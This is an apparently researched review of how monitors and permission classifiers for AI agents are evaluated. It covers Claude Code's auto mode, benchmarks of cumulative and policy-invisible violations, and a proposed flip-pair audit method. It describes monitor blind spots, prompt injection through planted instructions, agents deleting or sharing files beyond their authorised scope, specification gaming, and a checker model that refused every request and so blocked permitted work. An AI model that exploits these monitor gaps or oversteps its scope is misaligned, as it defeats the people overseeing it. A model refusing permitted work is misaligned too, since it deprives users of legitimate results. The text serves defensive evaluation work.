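A monitor of an agent has only a partial record of a longer task and often has to judge the next command before the agent runs it, whereas a moderation model usually has the whole post when it gives a verdict.

Suppose that, without a ticket, the maintenance agent copies rates.csv into /scratch at its tenth step and corrects a price in the copy at its thirtieth. At its sixtieth step, it runs a release script that sends everything in that folder to the billing server. The last command contains neither the file's name nor a price, so the monitor can detect the violation only if it connects the three steps and has information about what the release script does. It also needs to have information about which server receives the files, because the same steps would be harmless on a test server. A monitor could interpret its specification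 perfectly and still lack this information.

### Monitors without an operator's rules

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, gave 22 language models a user's request and another model's response, and asked whether the response contained misbehaviour. The 3,010 samples form 1,505 pairs, each with one bad response and one acceptable one. They cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

- Safety and permission violations (1,172 samples), such as code that would let an attacker inject a script into a web page.
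- Sycophancy and bias (962 samples), where a hint in the prompt steers a model to a wrong answer.
- Specification gaming (876 samples), where a model exploits a loophole in how someone will check its work, for example by inventing academic references that nobody will look up. ("Specification" here means the intended goal of the task, not a monitor's rules.)

The samples are answers, code and written reasoning, with no logs of tool calls, which puts them somewhere between moderation and agent monitoring. The monitors also received no rules from an operator, so the results mostly reflect the monitors' own priors.

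Across the 22 models, miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed the least, and two Llama 3.1 models raised the most false alarms. Models that missed less tended to flag more harmless responses, with a correlation of −0.54 between miss rate and false alarm rate. The correlation is only moderate because some models, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, did comparatively well on both. All of these models are weaker than today's best, but a trusted monitor may well be one like these.

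Asking the monitors to quote evidence for each flag led to the same trade-off. They missed fewer safety and permission violations but raised many more false alarms, perhaps because the requirement made them more likely to treat harmless text as evidence of a violation.

The researchers also tested whether training on misbehaviour that is easy to produce would help a monitor detect subtler kinds. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on up to 153,581 examples of the first two kinds, none of which involved specification gaming. Each cell below gives the miss rate and then the false alarm rate, in percent.

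| Training data | Test: unsafe code | Test: gaming in code | Test: gaming in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 29 | 49 / 35 | 33 / 11 |
| Unsafe code only | 0 / 3 | 86 / 6 | 47 / 0 |
| Sycophantic answers only | 21 / 67 | 7 / 89 | 1 / 64 |
| All examples | 0 / 2 | 70 / 7 | 35 / 2 |

Training on everything almost eliminated errors on unsafe code, but the miss rate for gaming in code rose from 49% to 70%. Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the gains do not carry over reliably to unfamiliar misbehaviour.

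The miss rate alone makes the trained model look worse than it is, since its false alarms on the same test fell from 35% to 7%. With equal numbers of good and bad responses, accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates. Training raised accuracy from 58% to about 62% on gaming in code, and from 56% to 99% on unsafe code. So it made the monitor much less likely to flag gaming but only slightly more accurate at detecting it. Training on sycophantic answers instead produced a monitor that flagged nearly everything.

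An operator who trains a monitor on obvious incidents should expect a similar risk. The monitor may become excellent at detecting those incidents, but its new flagging threshold may be wrong for everything else.

### When the same action has different authority behind it

Guard models come with a definition of harm that their developers wrote mainly for text. When Ray (2026) tested one of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, in *What Can Be Enforced?*, the model flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set of 60 tool calls, but only 54% of 35 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. The false-block rates were similar, at 9% and 10%. Ray attributes the gap in detection to a definition of harmful content that only partly covers what agents can do wrong.

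That is plausible, but the AgentDojo test was also a poor basis for any conclusion, because Ray gave the model only the instructions, with no record of what the agent had done or read. An instruction to send a payment may be an ordinary task if the user typed it but a violation if a stranger planted it in an email. Models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with the labels, which suggests that the text often lacked the information needed to judge it.

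In a cleaner test, Ray supplied the missing fact, the source of the instruction, and found that small monitors can make almost no use of it. He showed each of 123 actions twice with identical wording, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from untrusted tool output, which had no authority to give orders. A monitor that looked only at the action would rate both versions equally and score 50%. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 56%, because it gave both versions the same rating in 108 of the 123 pairs. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 97%.

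Ray also let monitors block an agent's tool calls while it worked. A blocked agent tries something else, so the monitor's verdict affects which actions it has to judge next. An operator therefore can't fully predict how a monitor will perform from its error rates on recorded actions. The 3-billion-parameter monitor cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs by blocking 78% of all calls, but the agent completed 18% of its tasks instead of 25%. In a paired test of 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the 7-billion-parameter monitor and 22 succeeded only with it, though some of those 22 may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

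### Violations spread over several steps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between local and cumulative violations. A local violation is evident from the proposed action itself, while a cumulative one is evident only in light of earlier steps, as with the release script.

In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and would see nothing odd in the file name.

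The researchers' monitor is conventional software that makes no calls to a language model. It logs each tool call and tracks where every file came from. If $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the set of sources from which file $z$ descends, then a new file $z'$ that the agent writes from inputs $z_1, \dots, z_k$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \mathcal{L}(z_1) \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{L}(z_k)$$

A file inherits the ancestors of everything that went into it, so report.csv stays linked to the raw invoices whatever the agent names it. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's policy. It then returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its log is incomplete, "unknown".

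It caught 38 of 40 local violations (95%) and 69 of 80 cumulative ones (86%), counting "unknown" as a miss. The researchers then removed one component at a time. The table's first column of figures covers only the 80 cumulative violations. The other two columns come from separate sets of 120 harmless checkpoints and 120 runs under attack.

| Monitor | Cumulative violations caught | False alerts | Unsafe actions that went through |
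|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Without file ancestry | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 | 27 of 120 |

Without the policy, the monitor caught 37.5% of the cumulative violations, and its false alert rate rose from about 4% to 12.5%. Hossain and colleagues infer that generic warnings about sensitive actions cannot replace the user's own restriction. No other removal clearly worsened both kinds of error, so this result differs from the trade-off in AutoMonitor-Bench. Flagging more readily can reduce misses while raising false alarms, but it wouldn't supply the restriction that this auditor may see only totals.

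This is the closest direct evidence that an operator's rule contributes something a general sense of danger does not. However, the 80 cases are five scripted variants of each of 16 attacks, so they amount to far fewer than 80 independent tests. The monitor is also untrained, so it lacks a language model's prior knowledge of the many ways an action can be harmful. A language model might have caught more without the policy, but it would still have had no basis for flagging an ordinary-looking report sent to the auditor.

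People can also misjudge an agent's actions even with complete evidence. In the same study, volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the violating actions. Others who saw the user's restriction and a full log of the agent's steps still approved 32.5%.

### Facts that are missing from the record

The invoice monitor's log contained everything it needed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies cases in which the deciding fact is outside the log. Their benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 office requests that would break a company's policy and 60 similar ones that would not.

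In one case, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, called "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see. Nothing the agent can see, including the file's name, reveals this. In other cases, the recipient no longer works with the company, or an email thread that the user wants to delete is relevant to an ongoing legal dispute.

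Five models acting as agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, committed the violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The study did not test language models as monitors, but a monitor reading the same record would lack the same facts.

Wu and Gong next put the company's general rules in the agents' prompt but still withheld the facts about particular people and files. Violations fell from 286 of 300 to 122. The drop is surprisingly large, given that the agents often had no sound way to apply the rules. Some of it may have come from general caution. The researchers counted violations on the safe requests but didn't report how often the agents refused them.

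Two automatic checkers also scanned the agents' original records. The first searched visible content for patterns such as sums of money or the word "salary" and caught 40% of the violations. The second, called Sentinel, could look up each person's status and each document's permitted audience. It caught 88%, with five false alarms in about 600 records.

Sentinel benefited from a company directory that was complete and correct by design. In a separate simulation, it caught every violation with the full directory, but only about 52% with half of the entries deleted. A company with outdated ownership records would have a similar problem, and rewriting the monitor's specification wouldn't fix it.

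### Claude Code's auto mode

All of these difficulties arise in Claude Code, where auto mode uses a classifier to decide whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead. Many actions never reach the classifier. In the design Anthropic described when it introduced auto mode, the software automatically allows file searches and edits inside the project directory, since people can review those edits later through version control. If rates.csv were in that directory, the agent could change a price with its editing tool, and the classifier would never check the change against the company's rule.

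An operator can add separate permission rules, which the software checks before consulting the classifier. These rules match patterns in tools and commands, so they could block every edit to rates.csv but couldn't check whether a ticket had approval. Many real instructions are also hard to express as such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares these controls with the security instructions in CLAUDE.md, a project file that both the agent and the classifier read. An automatic count found a matching control for 16.6% of the instructions, but human annotations suggest that the true share is well below that. The count often included controls that could block the right file but couldn't express the whole condition. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains. Operators have to rely on a model to interpret most of these instructions.

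The classifier has three slots, for the trusted environment, block rules and exceptions, which already contain Anthropic's defaults. More than twenty default block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security (including switching off logging), acting on untrusted material and bypassing review. The default exceptions permit harmless actions that would otherwise match a block rule, such as installing packages listed in the project's files.

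Anthropic has since divided the block rules into hard and soft rules. According to its current guide, hard rules apply whatever the user wants, while an exception or an explicit request for the exact action overrides a soft rule. Operators write all of these entries in ordinary prose.

This order of precedence can change what a rule means. If the company enters its rule about rates.csv as a soft block, a user can override it without a ticket by asking for the exact edit. If the company makes it a hard block, it has to write the ticket exception into the rule, because an entry in the exceptions slot would have no effect. A developer's personal exception can also override the organisation's soft block. A tester who has only the organisation's rules might then record a correct verdict as a failure to follow them.

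### What Anthropic's error rates measure

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to err towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first stage flags. Anthropic reports these results:

| Test material | Cases | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
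| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed most of the false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant one for honest mistakes by agents, but it is also the least certain because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

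Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages, so that the classifier received only tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had explicitly requested. Whether an agent's action is acceptable depends largely on the request, and a monitor without the request has to rely on how dangerous the command looks.

In a later experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts. Anthropic reports that the testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% at the start of a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But each command was recognizably dangerous on its own, so the result may not extend to violations that depend on something the agent did fifty steps earlier.

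The classifier also makes some errors because it lacks relevant facts. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it on synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public or contains unsaved work. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Miss rates can still be higher when an agent deliberately tries to evade its monitor.

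None of these figures measures how well the classifier follows rules that users wrote. Neither report tests whether the classifier's verdicts change when an operator's entry changes. So a company that adds its rule about rates.csv can't use the 0.4% or the 17% to estimate how well the classifier will apply it.

### Stating the rule to three deployed checkers

An independent study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, comes closer to measuring this. The researchers gave 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, to Claude Code and two similar products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They recorded what each agent tried to do and whether the product's own permission checker approved it.

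At first, the checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They also blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the authorised actions, and none of the three showed a statistically significant ability to distinguish the two groups. These error rates are far worse than Anthropic's own, probably because every task involved consequential operations with loosely worded targets.

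Most of the misses involved rules missing from the specification, rather than failures to follow it. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output, so the checkers had to guess it.

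Yang, Zhou and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request. For the file deletion, it allowed only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called Alex and to the authentication component. They submitted the same recorded actions again, with these results:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
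| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because the researchers reran the baseline, and the checkers' results vary between runs. On the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's checker made 13, 10 and 16 errors in three runs without the rule. The improvement is much larger than that variation, though the fall in Codex's false blocks narrowly missed statistical significance.

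Both kinds of error fell, as they had when the invoice monitor was given the user's policy. Many of the authorised actions that Claude Code's checker had blocked were in practice conflict cases, since it flagged them by default and the new rule permitted them. Once the checker had the rule, it let nearly all of them through, so it followed its specification much better than the small moderation models did.

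The rules were easy to follow, however. They named an owner, an environment and a component, and such restrictions are unlikely to conflict with a model's safety training. The researchers also put the rules in the user's request, which the checkers already treat as the source of permission. They did not test Claude Code's slots for operators, where the same rules might have more or less influence.

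A stronger model did not substitute for the rule. With the original requests, a more capable OpenAI model missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, while the default missed 77. As Claude Code's monitor, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but false blocks on 224 authorised actions from another benchmark rose from 23 to 134.

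The researchers also tested how missing facts and missing rules interact. They ran nine models through the same checking procedure and varied the information they received. The table gives the share of out-of-scope actions that the models approved.

| What the checker could see | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs as well | 62% | 2% |
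| Current owner and status of each target as well | 59% | 1% |

The extra facts did not reduce misses overall without the rule, but with it they removed most of the remaining misses. The fact that a file belongs to somebody else is no reason to block its deletion unless ownership matters. Anthropic's classifier had done worse with tool results, but that test also restored the agent's own prose.

The rule hardly changed how GPT-5.6 Luna treated authorised actions when it saw only the request and the tool calls. It blocked 37% of them without the rule and 38% with it. The rule may have failed to change the model's prior. The model could also have been reasonably cautious, since a monitor that can't see who owns a file can't confirm that it belongs to Alex.

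## How can adherence be measured apart from accuracy?

The totals for GPT-5.6 Luna couldn't show whether it had ignored the new rule or lacked the facts to apply it. Accuracy scores are similarly ambiguous, because a model can give the right answer without following the specification. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models judge whether users' requests to a chatbot were safe, both with and without a written policy. Seeing the policy changed the models' average accuracy, scored against that policy, by no more than about two percentage points. The policy resembled the standards of large AI companies, so the models could find most of the right answers without reading it.

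The researchers then changed the policy. One version permitted any mention of self-harm and forbade any mention of sexual content, and another forbade even neutral information about sensitive topics. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the models changed only about 5%. The models that agreed best with human labels did not reliably adapt best, so an operator who chose a monitor by accuracy could easily choose one that adapts badly.

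To measure adherence, a tester has to change the specification and see what happens to the verdicts. Nobody seems to have published a complete audit of this kind for a monitor of agents, but existing studies provide the parts:

| Step | What the tester does | What the step isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No specification | Asks for verdicts without giving any rules | The monitor's prior |
| 2. Conflict cases | Picks out actions on which the prior and the correct label disagree | Cases in which a monitor can't be right by following its prior |
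| 3. Flip pairs | Submits each action under a specification that permits it and one that forbids it | Whether the verdict depends on the specification |
| 4. Single rules | Deletes or reverses one rule at a time | Which rule, if any, produced the verdict |
| 5. Same meaning, new form | Rewords and reorders the rules | The influence of wording and position |
| 6. Label check | Has people judge the actions under each specification | Mistakes in the test itself |

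### Finding the conflict cases

To estimate the prior, the tester should first ask whether the monitor would stop the action on its own judgement, rather than whether the action breaks a listed rule. When Li and colleagues removed the whole list of rules from their prompts, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and the models passed almost everything. But a monitor that has to decide whether an action breaks any listed rule is right to pass it when the list is empty.

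Barreto and colleagues warned that the answers are noisy, so the tester should use several wordings, repeat each one, and record how often the monitor flags each action. If the monitor flags a deletion in nine runs out of ten, it has a clear prior against that deletion, but a deletion flagged in only five is a poor conflict case.

Choosing conflict cases from only one baseline run also biases the result. Suppose a monitor flags a harmless command in three runs out of ten, and the tester's only baseline run is one of those three. The command then enters the set of conflict cases. On the next run the monitor will probably pass it, even if the new rule has no effect, and the tester will credit the rule with the change. To avoid this, the tester can choose the conflict cases from one set of runs and score the monitor on a new set of runs.

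The second step also needs correct labels. For the maintenance agent, a short program could produce provisional labels from the path, the file name and the status of the ticket. The tester should score the conflict cases separately, because overall accuracy can be high even when the monitor fails every one of them. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, tested a small classifier of agents' actions whose categories an operator can edit. After they split some categories into narrower ones, the classifier still labelled 20 of 24 actions correctly, or 83%. But the split changed the correct label for only four of the actions, and the classifier got all four wrong. For example, it labelled reading a password file as "Benign workspace action".

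### Scoring 200 flip pairs

Suppose a tester builds 200 flip pairs for the maintenance agent's monitor. Half of them involve deletions in /scratch, which one specification permits and another forbids. The other half involve price corrections in rates.csv, with one specification that requires a ticket and another that doesn't. The results are invented:

| Result for the pair | Pairs | Correct verdicts |
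|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 90 | 180 |
| Flagged both times | 70 | 70 |
| Passed both times | 30 | 30 |
| Reversed: flagged when permitted, passed when forbidden | 10 | 0 |

The monitor gets 280 of 400 verdicts right, an accuracy of 70%. Its pair score, the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right, is 45% (90 of 200). In half of the pairs, the monitor gives the same verdict under opposite rules. The Policy Shift Score is the same idea as the pair score, averaged over images.

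As in the image test, a monitor that ignores its specification has a pair score of 0% and one that tosses a coin scores about 25%, though both are about 50% accurate. More generally, a monitor that flags at random with probability $q$, whatever the specification, gets both verdicts in a pair right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%.

Let $a$ be the share of pairs with both verdicts right and $r$ the share of reversed pairs. Then

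$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - r}{2}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.45 and $r$ is 0.05, which gives an accuracy of 0.70. A monitor with the same accuracy could have a pair score as low as 40%, if it reversed no pairs, or as high as 70%, if it reversed 30% of them.

Reversed pairs also help estimate how many right pairs are due to chance. Random changes of verdict produce right pairs and reversed pairs equally often, so if the ten reversals came from chance, roughly ten of the 90 right pairs probably did too. Alloula and colleagues measure the share of verdicts that change with the policy, and report accuracy beside it. This monitor would score 50% on their measure, which counts reversals as successes.

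The pair score also has sampling error. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 52%. This assumes that the pairs are independent. If the tester had written 50 scenarios and made four similar variants of each, the results within a scenario would probably resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants, the 200 pairs would contain about as much information as 80 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 34% and 56%.

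Running a monitor on the same pairs again doesn't show how its score would change on a new set of actions. The monitor can repeat its answers perfectly and still do much better or worse on the new set. When Song and colleagues repeated their image tests, many of the models gave nearly identical results each time, so the spread was often 0.0. They state that this spread is not a confidence interval.

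### A monitor that reads only the tone

A high pair score doesn't prove that a monitor applied the rules to the action. If one specification is strict throughout and the other is lenient throughout, a monitor can flag everything under the first, pass everything under the second, and get every pair right without looking at the actions.

The tester can prevent this by making each specification stricter in one place and looser in another:

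| | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk deletion in /scratch | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Price correction without a ticket | Forbidden | Permitted |

A monitor that responds only to a specification's tone now gives both actions the same verdict under any one specification, so it is right about only one of them each time. If it flags everything under A and passes everything under B, it gets both verdicts on the price correction right and both verdicts on the deletion wrong, which makes the deletion a reversed pair. Reversed pairs would then be as common as correct ones.

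### Changing one rule at a time

Deleting one rule tests whether that rule was responsible for a flag. The tester should count only violations that the monitor flagged when the rule was present, because a monitor that missed a violation with the rule will probably miss it without the rule too. A flag that remains after the deletion, as most of DynaGuard's did in Li and colleagues' test, is a warning sign but isn't conclusive, because the specification no longer covers the flagged behavior.

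Reversing the rule removes that justification. The tester writes that edits to rates.csv need no ticket, instead of deleting the sentence about the file. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tried reversal on Qwen2.5-7B, which graded medical answers against written criteria. They reversed the criterion and kept each conversation and answer the same. The judge changed its verdict for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another.

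Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, but a criterion doesn't always have a clear opposite. If a criterion requires the correct dose of a drug and the reversed one requires an incorrect dose, an answer that gives no dose fails both. For an agent's monitor, the tester can avoid this by making sure one version of the rule clearly permits the action and the other clearly forbids it.

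Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and swapped a satisfactory answer for an unsatisfactory one. The judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The judge therefore had trouble detecting whether an answer met a criterion, so its failures on reversed criteria can't all count as evidence of a stubborn prior. An audit of a monitor should include a similar control, in which the specification stays the same and one decisive detail of the action changes, because a monitor can have this weakness despite high overall accuracy. Hu and colleagues' classifier was 96.9% accurate at finding vulnerable computer code in functions from a large collection, but only 50.0% accurate on matched pairs.

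The tester also needs actions whose correct verdict does not change with the rule. Hu and colleagues edited five kinds of rule, including rules about recipients and about how long a company may keep data. Half of their 60 test actions needed a new verdict after the edit and half did not. Their classifier gives two separate outputs for each action, with these results:

| Output | Correct where the verdict should change | Correct where it should stay the same |
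|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

When the researchers cut the time limit for keeping data from 90 days to 30, the first output still classified all six newly forbidden actions as compliant. The second output flagged them, but it also flagged six actions that kept data for 14 days, which the rule still permitted. If the test had left out actions whose status did not change, the second output would have scored perfectly.

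### Changing the words but not the rules

In the fifth step, every verdict should stay the same. Weng and colleagues had a language model rewrite a safety policy in three ways: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with others of equal force, and moving exceptions from the middle of the text to the front. Three people then compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the strength of its obligations, its scope, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default verdict and the implied level of risk. The researchers kept only the rewrites that all three people accepted on every point.

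Models also change some verdicts when nothing in the prompt has changed, so the researchers ran the original prompt three times and subtracted this background rate. They call the remainder the excess flip rate:

| Model | Verdicts that differed between identical runs | Excess flips after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
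| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes were ordinary variation between runs, so it would have looked very sensitive to wording if that variation had not been subtracted. Moving the exceptions had a clear effect on three of the five models, and DeepSeek's excess rate for that change alone was 9.1%. An operator whose rules depend on phrases such as "unless the task cites an approved ticket" should therefore test the exception in different positions.

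A stable verdict can still be wrong. In one of Weng and colleagues' examples, an agent correctly refuses a clearly illegal request. A judge labelled the record unsafe in every run under the original policy, then safe after the policy's exceptions were moved to the front. The second verdict looks right, although the researchers count the change as a measurement failure and it does show an unwanted effect of layout. A monitor that ignored its specification completely would also pass this stability test, so passing means little without the flip pairs.

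Changing the order of the rules can even raise accuracy. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules, GuardReasoner-3B's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.1%, although it kept the same verdict in only about 66% of cases. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. If an operator tested only one order, these models' scores would depend partly on which order the operator chose.

### Having people check the labels

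Testers often get labels wrong when they edit rules, for example by assuming, as Barreto and colleagues did, that a new rule reverses every verdict. *SingGuard* (2026) avoids this in its training data by working out each label again from the edited rule, then having other models check that the two agree. Models that check labels may misread rules in the same way as the monitor, so people should check at least a sample.

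The way people check the labels also matters. On Song and colleagues' image benchmark, people who couldn't see the official labels matched about 90% of them. When people saw the official labels and judged whether they were reasonable, they accepted 95%. The gap partly reflects careless reading of long policies, but people may also accept an answer too easily once they have seen it. It is safer to have reviewers label the action before they see the official label.

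Even a few wrong labels can lower the pair score. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the mistakes are independent, a perfect monitor will match both labels in only $0.95^2$, or about 90%, of the pairs. A difference of a few points between two very good monitors could come from errors in the labels.

Sometimes reviewers disagree because the rule is ambiguous, as with the script that regenerates rates.csv. The tester should set these cases aside before looking at the monitor's verdicts, report how many there were, and ask the operator to clarify the rule. After seeing the verdicts, the tester would be too tempted to excuse the monitor's mistakes by calling the rule ambiguous.

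### Why a new threshold can't repair a wrong ranking

Raising the threshold score for sending an action to a reviewer makes an over-flagging monitor flag fewer actions, but it doesn't correct the ranking if the monitor has scored permitted actions above violations.

Suppose the maintenance agent takes 10,000 actions, including 20 violations, and the monitor scores them like this:

| Actions | Number | Score |
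|---|---|---|
| Obvious violations, such as setting every price to zero | 10 | 0.9 |
| Permitted deletions in /scratch | 80 | 0.8 |
| Quiet violations, such as correcting one digit without a ticket | 10 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 0.1 |

If the company reviews the top 50 actions, it catches the ten obvious violations, and the other 40 actions are permitted deletions. Reviewing the top 90 catches the same ten violations. The company has to review 100 actions to catch all 20 violations, or 199 if 99 of the ordinary actions also score above 0.3. If the monitor followed the specification and gave the permitted deletions a score of 0.1, the company would need only 20 reviews instead of 100.

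Standard summary measures barely reflect the problem. AUC, a common one, is the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random permitted action. In this example it is 0.996, yet a company that can review only 90 actions would miss half of the violations. Ray points out that an AUC doesn't determine the miss rate at a given false alarm rate, and recommends that developers state the miss rate and false alarm rate they need.

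Ray also states a general limit that follows from a classical result in statistics. For any given score and miss rate, a rule based only on the score cannot reduce the false alarm rate below a certain minimum. A threshold achieves this minimum if higher scores always mean that a violation is more likely. That condition fails here because the actions at 0.8 are all permitted and those at 0.3 are all violations. An operator who knew this could review the actions at 0.9 and 0.3 and skip those in between. But real scores overlap, and a dangerous deletion outside /scratch might also score 0.8. Changing how the monitor scores the two kinds of action is more reliable.

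### Specifications that are too artificial

A tester can easily invent an unusual rule that no model has seen, but the results may overstate how well models follow custom specifications. Alloula and colleagues gave their models a policy under which only content about ball sports was unsafe. Most of the models classified every sports example correctly, although they had adapted badly to ordinary changes in a safety policy. A rule about ball sports rarely conflicts with what a model has learned about harm.

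The models had more trouble when the same policy permitted content that was harmful in the usual sense. The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got between 15% and 45% of those items wrong. The sports test is therefore a useful control. If a monitor can follow the artificial rule on harmless material but not on harmful material, a general inability to follow instructions probably isn't the cause.

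Alloula and colleagues found further evidence for this by renaming the verdicts. When the models sorted requests into class 1 and class 2 under the same definitions, with no mention of safety, they changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies as they had when judging safety. They must have understood much of the definitions that they had failed to apply as safety judges.

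Artificial specifications can also make adherence look worse than it is, as tests with swapped category names may have done. The main score should come from rules an operator might plausibly write, such as a ban on deleting temporary files during an audit.

### Too few violations

Real logs contain few violations. In the example with 10,000 actions, a random sample of 500 would contain only one on average. Hu and colleagues also had a small sample when they tried their classifier in simulated attacks on an agent. It let through no violations in the 48 cases they could check, but the 95% interval for the true rate still extends to 7.4%. For zero violations in $n$ tests, the upper limit of the interval they used is

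$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

To bring this below 1%, a tester would need about 380 violations with no misses. Hu and colleagues also ran the agent with no monitor and again found no violations in the cases they could check, so their test gives no evidence that the classifier prevented any.

A shortage of violations can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Ray tried to set thresholds that would keep the miss rate of 23 models below 5%, but every resulting threshold blocked everything. He had only 35 violations and used half of them at a time to set the threshold. His method needs at least 19 to guarantee a miss rate of 5%, so it would have blocked everything even for a perfect model.

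Testers can write violations themselves instead of waiting for them to occur. Accuracy on such a test won't predict accuracy in use, because violations are much more common in the test. Miss rates and false alarm rates aren't affected by how common violations are, but they still depend on which kinds of violation the tester thought to include.

### Explanations that cite a rule

A monitor can reach a verdict from its prior and find a suitable rule afterwards, so asking it which rule it used can't replace these steps. For example, only one rule in the specification mentions rates.csv, so a monitor that flags an edit to that file because changing prices looks suspicious can still easily cite the right rule.

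Some training methods may encourage this. Li and colleagues trained their guard model on explanations that a larger model wrote after being told the correct verdict, and Song and colleagues generated their training explanations in a similar way. This keeps the explanations consistent with the labels, but it also gives the model practice in justifying verdicts it didn't choose.

A tester can check whether the rule a monitor cites was the reason for its verdict by reversing that rule. Suppose the monitor flags a price correction made without a ticket and cites the rule that requires one. The tester then changes the specification to say that no ticket is necessary. If the monitor still flags the correction, but now cites a general duty to protect data, the ticket rule probably wasn't the reason for the first verdict.

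### Reporting both kinds of error for each rule

The 200 flip pairs give a false alarm rate of 40%, because the monitor flagged 80 of the 200 permitted actions. Its miss rate is 20%, because it passed 40 of the 200 forbidden ones. These figures are more useful than the accuracy of 70%, but they still combine two rules. The same 200 pairs might divide like this:

| Rule | Right both times | Flagged both times | Passed both times | Reversed | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
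|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions in /scratch | 28 | 66 | 2 | 4 | 70% | 6% |
| Edits to rates.csv | 62 | 4 | 28 | 6 | 10% | 34% |

With 100 pairs per rule, the margin of error on these rates is at most about nine percentage points, so the differences between the rules are far too large to be due to chance.

An average score can hide a model's failure on a single policy. Song and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter image model had a Policy Shift Score of 70.4 on the half of the benchmark with policies unlike those in its training, the highest of any model they tested. But it judged only 15.3% of the privacy questions in that half correctly, compared with 90.6% under more familiar policies. That half has only one privacy policy, for an identity-verification service that accepts only identity documents and bank cards. It therefore probably has no flip pairs for privacy, in which case the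 Policy Shift Score couldn't reflect the failure.

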